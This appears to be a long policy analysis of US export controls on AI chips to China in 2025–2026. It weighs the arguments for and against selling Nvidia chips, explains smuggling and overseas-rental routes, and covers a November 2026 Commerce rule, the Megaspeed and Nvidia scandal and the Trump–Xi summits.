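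Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group, makes a similar argument in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers, and thinks the scandal around Huang has distracted people from asking whether the controls work at all. But he also cites Beijing's own efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia, and the $47 billion chip fund it launched in May 2024. That fund came after the controls, which helps his case, but it was the third in a series that began in 2014, eight years before the controls. They may partly explain why it was about two and a half times as large as the first fund, but they can't explain why China started the series.

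Huawei's record is a better test. It announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. By Huawei's figures, the Ascend 910 of 2019 did 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 4,100. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100, had a TPP of about 2,000, so on paper Huawei was well ahead. TSMC made the 910 in Taiwan until 2020, when separate American rules aimed at Huawei ended that arrangement. Huawei's 910C, made with Chinese manufacturing technology, has less than a tenth of the TPP of Nvidia's Rubin.

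This is hard to reconcile with the claim that controls have made Huawei stronger, but it doesn't refute Huang, because the damage came from the controls on making chips, which keep Huawei from using advanced factories and machines. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips brought Huawei customers, and Huang is probably right about that. For now, though, the extra customers make little difference. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so Chinese companies that can't buy H200s mostly go without.

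Both effects were visible in November 2026, after Washington tightened its rules on chips and overseas data centres. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, and that China was pushing harder for self-reliance. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) also said that American pressure could speed up China's switch to domestic chips. But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Beijing would like Americans to believe this whether or not it is true.

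The argument that blocking Nvidia gives Huawei a protected market should become stronger when Huawei's chip shortage ends, because Huawei could then make the sales that Nvidia is barred from making. Someone worried about this could favor selling chips to China while tightening controls on chipmaking machines, so that Chinese developers would have a good foreign supplier and no easy way to replace it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on the machines were crucial to America's lead, according to AsiaOne. Amodei wants to withhold both the chips and the machines. He and Huang therefore disagree mainly about the next few years, when China's own chips will be scarce and imported chips will be most valuable to it.

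### Revenue for American research

Designing a new AI chip costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million, so a larger market can support more research. Huang told CNBC that China would probably be a $50 billion market within two or three years, and that missing it would be a "tremendous loss" for an American company, according to Fortune (2025). A year later he added that exports bring home tax revenue and jobs and spread American technical standards abroad, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

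The principle is sound, but Nvidia's current figures offer little support for it. In the quarter to October 2026, the company's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter while assuming no data-centre chip revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Even if Nvidia won the whole $50 billion market, it would add only about 11% to its annual revenue at the October quarter's rate.

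Even that overstates the gain, because Nvidia can't make enough chips for the customers it has. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter as it tried to secure more supply. During a shortage, chips made for China mostly replace chips that Nvidia would have sold to other customers. The exception is stock it already has and can't easily sell elsewhere.

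Nvidia is not short of money for research either. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, almost twelve times its licensed sales to China, and expected operating expenses of about $11 billion for the next quarter, including research. The need to fund research is for now the weakest argument for selling, though revenue from China would matter more if the AI boom elsewhere ended and left Nvidia with spare capacity.

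### Older chips as a middle course

Some Republicans defended the H200 decision as a compromise. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) describes their view that China would come to rely on a powerful but second-tier chip it can't make, while Blackwell stayed in the United States. Trump had similarly called the H20 "an old chip that China already has", according to NOTUS's *Critics of Trump’s Chip Deal Say It’s Undercutting His Efforts*.

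A few Democrats also saw merit in licensed sales. Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supported licences for Nvidia and AMD in August 2025. He told NOTUS that he preferred open sales to China getting the same chips without the US knowing where they went or how buyers used them. This is a good argument if licensed chips replace smuggled ones. If Chinese companies buy both, the US government learns about some of the chips, but China has more of them.

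Opponents reply that a large number of older chips can do the work of a smaller number of new ones. In July 2025 former officials warned that China's next generation of frontier AI would be "built on the backs of the H20", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). They reasoned that developers in both countries were betting on more compute for running models, which the H20 does well. Their prediction failed because Beijing discouraged purchases, so its failure is weak evidence about what the chips could have done. Volume is still a problem under the January 2026 rule, which by one estimate would allow about 890,000 H200s, equal to almost a third of all the compute Chinese companies had that spring.

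The limit has also risen. In July 2025 the middle course meant selling the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400. Five months later it meant selling the H200, which has more than six times that, and Trump had already talked of a cut-down Blackwell. If "older" means two generations behind the newest chip, full-strength Blackwell chips will qualify once Nvidia releases Rubin's successor.

Supporters can answer that a rising limit is reasonable, since the purpose is to keep America ahead and its chips improve too. That argument works for commercial competition but less well for the dangers that BIS cited in 2022, such as weapons design. A model good enough to help design weapons is dangerous whether or not an American laboratory has a better one.

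### Chips in exchange for rare earths

China dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets, and American factories can't replace them quickly. A president who needs magnets this month might sensibly let China buy an older chip to get them, particularly since BIS can revoke the licences later. By July 2025 senior officials were openly describing high-end AI chips as a "negotiating chip", according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina, scorned people in Washington who assume that America can end its dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly and painlessly.

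Events in late 2025 gave both sides some evidence. BIS extended its trade blacklist at the end of September, China announced broad new controls on rare earths ten days later, and at Busan each government suspended its measure. The American rule therefore had some value as a bargaining tool. But the H20 licences of July, part of an earlier deal over magnets, did not stop China from threatening the supply of rare earths again three months later.

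Gregory Meeks complained in January 2026 that the administration had treated controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations", as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports. Previous administrations had held that security controls were not negotiable, according to Lawfare. Refusing to bargain gives a rival less reason to make threats, because it can't win anything by them.

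Refusing to trade away the chip controls also makes it easier to ask allies for help. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips, and Washington has asked both to give up sales to China on security grounds. At the January hearing, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wanted them to match American controls in full, MeriTalk reports. A Dutch minister will find it harder to explain the lost sales to a Dutch company if Washington has just traded its own restrictions for magnets or a quarter of the revenue from chip sales. This is a prediction, and it is hard to point to an ally that has loosened its controls for this reason.

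Liccardo was willing to license the chips but objected to bargaining over them. He did not want the decision linked to revenue, in case the government compromised on security for the money.

### Checking the White House's defence

In his September 2026 statement to Roll Call, Kush Desai called Trump's export controls the most rigorous in modern history and blamed Biden for letting technology go abroad. He had told NOTUS in August 2025 that the Biden administration had let the H20 flow freely to China.

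The table shows the strongest Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese companies could legally buy in each period and compares its TPP with that of the best chip Nvidia was shipping at the time.

| Period | Chip | TPP | Share of Nvidia's best | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, until October (Biden) | H800 | 15,800 | 100% | No |
| 2024 to April 2025 (Biden, then Trump) | H20 | 2,400 | 15%, falling to 7% | No |
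| July 2025 to January 2026 (Trump) | H20 | 2,400 | 7%, falling to 4% | Yes |
| From January 2026 (Trump) | H200 | 15,800 | under 30%, falling to 11% | Yes |

Desai's charge against Biden is truer than his critics usually admit. For part of 2023, Chinese companies could buy a chip that calculated as fast as the best in the world, though Biden's officials closed that loophole within a year. Desai's complaint about the H20 is odder, because Trump's administration also allowed those sales for its first few months and, after a brief ban, had agreed to license them by the time Desai spoke. If Biden was wrong to allow H20 sales, it is difficult to see why Trump was right to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

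The claim about rigour is partly right about procedure. No earlier buyer of these chips had to accept conditions like the January rule's laboratory tests and quotas. But the administration was looser in September 2026 about what China could buy than Biden's had been when he left office. It had also stopped enforcing his worldwide licence rule and suspended its own extension of the blacklist. Democratic senators objected that the suspension gave affiliates of blacklisted companies a year to restructure so that they would escape the rule if it returned, as Nextgov's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025) reports. The tighter rules on overseas data centres came in November, too late to support Desai's September claim. The United States also banned nearly all trade with China from 1950 to 1971, so "in modern history" is wrong unless it excludes those years.

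The Trump administration had itself once argued against selling. Oren Cass, the chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank, opened his testimony in January 2026 by saying that advanced compute enables "novel military capabilities" and that denying it to adversaries was a matter of national security, then told the committee that he had copied the passage word for word from the administration.

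### Doubts about the race itself

Huang, Amodei and the signers of the letter all want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI but disagree about how. Some analysts think that using controls to stay ahead creates its own dangers. Triolo wrote in DigiChina after the Beijing summit that "every control invites retaliation", and that each round does more damage to companies, allies and supply chains. He thought new AI models with dangerous abilities called for safeguards, crisis channels and cooperation on defence, and that Washington should at least consider helping China to use such models defensively. Mueller objects that controls on compute can't work unless they spread to more and more of the digital economy.

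Selling chips to China might also make Beijing less willing to go to war over Taiwan, because a war could destroy factories that Chinese companies relied on. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the think tank CSIS pointed out in DigiChina that H200 purchases would tie China's AI industry more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. He thought this might make Beijing less willing to buy them. If China gets no chips from Taiwan, it has less to lose from a war. This is speculative, and Xi's views on Taiwan long predate AI chips, but supporters of strict controls seldom consider the risk.

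Others think an American lead would make an agreement easier to reach. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies gain an advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from their rivals, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. He hoped the rivals would eventually prefer accepting the offer to competing. A lead could also give American developers time to make their systems safer. But a government that expects to fall further behind may see a safety agreement as a way to keep it behind.

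The best evidence on this comes from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina that Chinese officials first treated it as hype or a pretext for restricting China's access. They then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed, which gave Beijing "a real incentive" to support a protocol on AI safety. Lee did not present this as a case for export controls, but her account suggests that being behind made China more interested in talking, at least about cyberattacks. China was also suspicious, and talks that begin with suspicion could easily fail.

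### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement over Huawei is about facts, some of which will become clear over time. If Huawei's shortage ends and its sales then rise mainly where Nvidia's are blocked, Huang will have been right about the protected market. If Beijing keeps limiting imports of good American chips after Chinese chips improve, Amodei will have been right that China can't become dependent. The effect on allies is also a factual question, but it is harder to observe because a government that refuses an American request may not give its real reason. Better evidence on any of these questions could change the mind of someone who wants America to lead.

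Evidence alone can't settle how much security to give up for Chinese magnets, or how much revenue would justify a small increase in China's military power. People who agree on every forecast may also weigh near-term and later risks differently. Huang asks Americans to accept a stronger Chinese AI industry now in the hope of a weaker Chinese chip industry later, and anyone who expects the next few years to be the most dangerous will reject that trade.

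Mueller disagrees with nearly everyone else about the standard for judging export controls. He asks whether they serve "the global public interest", which makes the benefits of cheaper computing to Chinese users a reason to sell. ECRA directs the President to consider American security and the American economy, and the letter's signers argued on those terms too.

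## How do restricted chips reach China anyway?

Chinese companies get access to restricted chips in two main ways. Smugglers buy the chips through companies in other countries and send them to China in breach of American rules, which officials call diversion. Chinese developers also rent chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet, which was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimated in the spring of 2026 that rented chips gave China more than twice as much compute as smuggled ones. Both routes weaken the policy that Tokuda and her co-signers wanted, because buyers that Washington turns down may still get access to the chips through someone else.

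### Diversion through third countries

Diversion works by hiding the final buyer. An exporter sells chips to a company in a country where the sale is allowed. That company, which may run a real data centre or may be a shell company, then sends the chips on to China, often through another country and with documents that name a different destination. Each seller in the chain knows its own customer but may know little about who buys from that customer.

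The rules gave smugglers a reason to hide who owned the buyer. American exporters already needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. In practice, they didn't need one to supply a Singaporean or Malaysian company with no known Chinese parent.

Nobody knows how many chips people smuggle into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024. Ten thousand chips would amount to less than half a percent of the compute that ChinaTalk later counted for Chinese companies, while 300,000 would amount to about a tenth. The range is so wide because researchers have to infer the total from the cases that come to light.

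The 2026 estimates are higher, at 452,000 H100-equivalents from ChinaTalk and 660,000 from Epoch AI, but not much more certain. They can't be compared directly with the figure for 2024 because they cover more than one year and measure computing power rather than the number of chips.

Known prosecutions account for little of the smuggling. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a smuggling ring dealing in at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $40,000 each, that is some 4,000 chips. The department called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" a few hours before Trump announced his approval of H200 sales.

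In 2026 a Chinese national was charged over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's usually do, that would be about 7,300 chips. Even if prosecutors prove the charges, the two cases together would account for only about 2.5% of the smuggled compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. We can't tell from the court cases whether investigators miss nearly all smuggling or the estimates are too high.

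### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia sends its code and data there over the internet, trains its model on the rented machines and downloads the result, so no chip enters China. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS counted shipping hardware or handing over code as an export, but did not count letting a foreigner use a program on someone else's server.

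BIS gave this advice years before it controlled AI chips, and by 2026 the results were odd. The conditions BIS published in the Federal Register in January required a Chinese company that bought licensed H200s to screen its remote users to keep out blacklisted parties. But the same company could generally rent much more powerful Blackwell chips in Malaysia without an American licence.

A Chinese developer that trains a model on chips rented abroad keeps the model even if the rental ends. If the aim is to slow China's progress in AI, as the letter's signers wanted, it therefore matters little where the chips are. There was a case for leaving the rental market alone, because Washington can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia and cut off its supply of new chips, but has no such control over a chip smuggled into China. The data centre's operator also earns rent, and Nvidia makes a sale.

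### The Commerce rule of November 2026

BIS filed a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, at the height of the scandal over Nvidia, and it took effect three days later. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) had already reported on 31 August that such limits were under consideration.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was publicly criticising the Commerce Department at the time, so the White House may have stopped trusting Commerce to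 write the rule, or Commerce may have wanted it known that the rule was not its own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" throughout because of an executive order, but it covers the same chips as before.

Its main provision concerns companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply these companies with a significant amount of compute. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster explain that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between linked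 buildings. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, which should make shell companies harder to use.

The licence requirement also covers chips that are already abroad. If an operator bought chips for other customers and later begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit, it needs a licence to do so. Operators already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters because BIS can't easily punish a Malaysian company directly, but it can stop the company from buying more American chips.

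The deadline is tight because BIS also has 90 days to settle an application, and some kinds of delay don't count toward that limit. An operator could apply on the first day and still have no answer in February.

To prevent diversion, the rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Commerce has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

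Another provision targets companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless there is evidence otherwise. BIS has now left fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

### What the rule leaves open

Wiley's lawyers concluded that BIS had materially narrowed its old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The headline of Select Committee chairman John Moolenaar's statement welcoming the rule, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), therefore overstates the change.

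The largest opening is that BIS will consider applications to serve Chinese companies case by case, without a presumption of denial. The administration can still approve as much remote compute for China as it likes. It could also trade such approvals to Xi for something else, as it traded access to the H20 for rare-earth magnets.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. Some of China's largest AI developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, run shops or social media. The chips that run a recommender system could also train a language model, and an operator would have to monitor what its customer was running to tell which one it was.

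The 12 million TPP limit is a smaller gap. It allows about 760 H100s, on which a training run that would keep 10,000 H100s busy for three months would take more than three years. A developer therefore can't train a leading model under the limit, though it could train a small one or serve customers. Chinese companies also couldn't easily spread their existing rentals over many small sites. ChinaTalk estimated that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, which would need some 1,350 separate data centres with no links between them.

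The requirement for data centres outside the five listed countries depends on what the seller knows about the users, and smugglers set up shell companies to hide who the users are. The duty to investigate owners should help, but BIS would have to check the findings, and it is already short of experts.

There may also be disputes about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese users. Morrison Foerster calls some of what BIS asserts about this in the rule "contestable". If BIS tried to punish a company for serving those users before November, the company could cite the bureau's own advice from 2009 and 2014. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

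Even with these gaps, Moonshot and Z.AI reportedly expected the rule to delay their next models.

### Megaspeed

The November scandal began with Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Such diversion would be hard to detect from outside, because a rental company has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips and an inspector would have to count them to learn whether any were missing.

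Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia endorsed the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) that the company dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International. Both accounts could be right if Huang relaunched an existing company in 2023.

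*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found from Megaspeed's accounts that the company had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets in 2024. The Straits Times saw no sign of activity when it visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025. Cheong and Liang also traced a financing link between Megaspeed and Alibaba. That link is not evidence of smuggling, since a Chinese company that wanted to rent chips abroad might well help finance the company renting them out.

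American officials had suspected Megaspeed for a long time. In a joint statement reported by Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the Commerce and Justice Departments gave this sequence:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites and interviewed Alice Huang.
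- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The United States did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. During that time, Nvidia's own list would not have stopped other suppliers from dealing with Megaspeed.

### The scandal at Nvidia

By 10 November 2026 the US government was looking into a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed and was alleged to be a Chinese agent. This matters for export policy because Megaspeed had been a major Nvidia customer and Jensen Huang had personally lobbied Trump to allow chip sales to China. Beijing denied the spying allegations, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026).

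The allegation, if true, would be more relevant to how carefully Nvidia checked Megaspeed as a customer than to Huang's views on exports. It would not show that anyone in Beijing influenced those views. Huang had an obvious commercial reason to want the Chinese market, and his arguments for selling there depend on the evidence about Huawei and Nvidia's revenue.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November during an internal investigation. Nvidia's board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and appointed the investor Harvey Jones as the company's first chairman. The shares fell 10% before the market opened, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026).

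Megaspeed said in its first statement, issued the same day, that it took its duty to obey American export law "extremely seriously" and would work openly with the US government. It later said it was investigating whether it had complied, and announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

The same day, three Republican committee chairmen, Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, asked Huang, Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The chairmen called the affair "a prime example" of why Congress should pass four export-control bills. Huang testified in December.

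Singapore and Malaysia confirmed that they were investigating too. Singapore said it had looked into "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and might then have gone somewhere else, Tang reported. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Neither government had said that chips reached China, but Singapore's account fits the usual pattern of diversion, in which goods go somewhere other than their declared destination.

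### Lutnick and the Commerce Department

Bessent had said that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Attention then turned to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 15 November The New York Times reported that Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick ran for decades before handing it to his sons, had worked with data centre companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese clients (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). One was Bitdeer, a Singaporean firm building a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that may serve the Chinese internet company Tencent. Cantor acted as a sales agent when Bitdeer offered up to $1 billion of its shares in 2026.

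Selling a client's shares is ordinary work for a firm like Cantor, and renting chips to Tencent from Malaysia was generally legal at the time. The report raises the question of a conflict of interest but doesn't show that Lutnick or Cantor broke a rule. That question became more pressing the next day because, under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence to serve Tencent on a large scale, and Lutnick's department will decide case by case whether to grant it.

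Also on 15 November, Bessent told Fox News that Congress did not need to pass new controls. "We have all the rules we need," he said. "We just need them enforced." But a day later, BIS issued a major new rule that his department had helped write. Bessent also demanded that Nvidia's board and its outside lawyers say within ten days whether the company had ignored signs that shell companies were sending chips to China. He wanted the board to choose its next chief executive from outside the company.

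On 16 November Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. According to Tang, he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce and Justice released their joint statement late the same day. It showed that Commerce had opened the case in 2024, which in effect answered Bessent, but it did not explain the delay in blacklisting the company.

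If Trump is right that Lutnick delayed action against a suspected smuggler to keep Beijing happy, then Lutnick made the kind of chip concession the letter opposes, without announcing it or asking for anything in return. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, and Lutnick could also have delayed to protect the criminal investigation.

### The end of Hopper shipments and Huang's return

Kress announced on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. Beijing was already holding back H200 imports, which would be reason enough to stop. The new rule is a less likely explanation, because it concerns data centres abroad and left the licences for direct H200 sales in place. Politics may also have contributed. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*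 (2026) quoted Jones, the new chairman, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, eight days after Bessent told it to look elsewhere. The next day four senior House Democrats wrote to Trump about his part in this, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026). They were Gregory Meeks, Frank Pallone, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members of the committees on foreign affairs, energy and commerce, the judiciary, and oversight.

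They made two main allegations, both based on news reports. The first was that Trump learned before the public did that Huang might be compromised, and still took him to China on Air Force One. The second was that Trump joined the board's meeting to argue for Huang's return. They added that Huang apparently still sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

Trump at first denied hearing of the security concerns in May, the month of the Beijing summit. He later conceded that someone might have mentioned them, but said they had made little impression on him. The Democrats quoted this remark back to him.

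The four asked when Trump was told and by whom, what he did about it, and whether anyone was investigating Huang's relationship or his lobbying. They also asked for all communications between the administration and Nvidia's board from 12 to 23 November. As members of the minority, they can't enforce these requests. Meeks's right to see export licence applications may not help him, because sellers generally needed no licence to ship chips to Malaysia when Megaspeed was buying them.

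The blacklisting began to affect Megaspeed's business in December, when the data centre company DayOne cut ties with SpeedMatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

The most direct report of restricted chips in China came on 28 November, when Bloomberg found that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell technology in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The link does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips. But the United States has not approved any Blackwell data-centre chip for sale to China, so if the companies installed B200s or B300s, someone diverted them. Tokuda and her co-signers most wanted to keep these chips from China.

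## What did Trump and Xi decide about chips?

Trump and Xi announced no concession on AI chips at the September summit in Washington or at their second meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. American policy tightened on the day of the second meeting, when new BIS limits on Chinese use of chips abroad took effect. Trump may still have made a concession less visible than a sale, such as delaying a new rule. There is no sign that Tokuda's letter changed what he did.

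### The September summit

Neither government had said much about chips before Xi arrived. On 23 September the White House spokesman Kush Desai praised the existing controls but did not promise to keep them out of the talks. Beijing was showing its view mainly through customs enforcement. On 19 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s that Washington had licensed, though Nvidia's accounts show that some had got through.

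During the visit Trump dismissed reporters' questions about policy. The most definite result was a two-month extension of the trade truce, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would give the two sides "more time to see what we can do on the economic front", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). He also said China had kept its promise to buy soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short.

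The extension is the closest the summit came to a concession on export controls. If it covers the whole Busan deal, the United States also agreed to wait two more months before restoring its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. That delay would make little difference to AI chips, because any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence to buy them.

The two governments also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described the American imports covered as consumer and "non-sensitive" goods, and the exports as including farm products and medical devices. Advanced chips would not fit easily in either group. A new Board of Trade is to handle such trade matters.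 The White House said the board began operating during the visit, but China's commerce ministry dated its first meeting to 13 November. Both could be right if officials set up the board in September and first met formally in November.

The governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel was probably still a plan. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes an agreement to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other, and quotes Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Greer compared the idea to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin, and said officials would meet again on AI within a month.

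Meeks, Bera and Jacobs had asked for such a channel in their letter five days before Tokuda's. Xi accepted it without any announced concession on chips in return, so Khanna and the other Democrats who wanted both strict controls and safety talks did not have to choose between them. But Xi gives up very little by agreeing to a channel for reporting incidents, and he might ask for more in exchange for inspections or limits on training.

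### What Greer ruled out

Greer gave the clearest American statement about chips on 25 September, the last day of the visit. He called the best licensed chips "crown jewels of American technology" and said conversations about them were "not really happening in these negotiations", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

This is good evidence that American negotiators did not offer Blackwell chips as part of the trade package, but weaker evidence about what Trump said to Xi in private. After the Beijing summit in May, Greer said that the two sides did not discuss chip controls, but Trump then acknowledged that the H200 had come up. Greer's "not really" is also not a flat denial, and he was speaking only of the negotiations then under way. Al Jazeera's summary line mentions continuing discussions on "technology transfer licensing" without explaining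 what that covers, and ChinaTechNews.com listed technology restrictions among the questions that the short truce left for the next round.

The Chinese side was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi welcomed a new trade arrangement and wanted the two countries to shorten their list of problems, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the talks lists AI, Taiwan, the Korean Peninsula and the Middle East, but not chips. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as progress towards a "fair and reciprocal relationship". CBS News, reporting what both governments had published, saw no major breakthroughs, and a promise of Blackwell chips would have been one.

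### Could there have been a private promise?

A topic's absence from an official summary is weak evidence that the leaders didn't discuss it, because each government writes its own summary and can leave out whatever it finds awkward. Beijing's summary of the November meeting omitted the truce, farm purchases, rare earths, chip controls, the Nvidia scandal and two detained Americans, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Yet Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump said in his opening remarks that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". Unless he dropped the request, the Chinese summary left out something he raised.

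A promise to allow China better chips would be harder to hide than a discussion of them, because the chips would eventually have to ship. To allow sales of Blackwell data-centre chips to China, BIS would have to amend its January rule publicly or grant confidential licences despite its own presumption of denial. Even sales under confidential licences would appear in Nvidia's quarterly figures, and the company's November forecast assumed no such revenue from China through January 2027. So if Trump promised Xi better chips in September, Nvidia did not expect to deliver them soon.

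Trump could still have promised something for later. The link between the H20 licences and rare-earth magnets became public only after Huang had announced the licences, and a similar bargain from September could still be revealed.

Delaying a new rule could also be a concession. The US government was considering limits on overseas data centres by the end of August, but BIS did not issue them until well after Xi's visit. If Paul Triolo is right that the Busan truce depends on avoiding major escalations, Trump had a reason to hold back the rule until Xi had left. But complicated rules often take months to write, and no official has said that the summit delayed this one.

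### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, three days after BIS issued the new chip rule. China's commerce ministry had expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the day after the rule was issued, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that American officials had expected such a response and were preparing for it.

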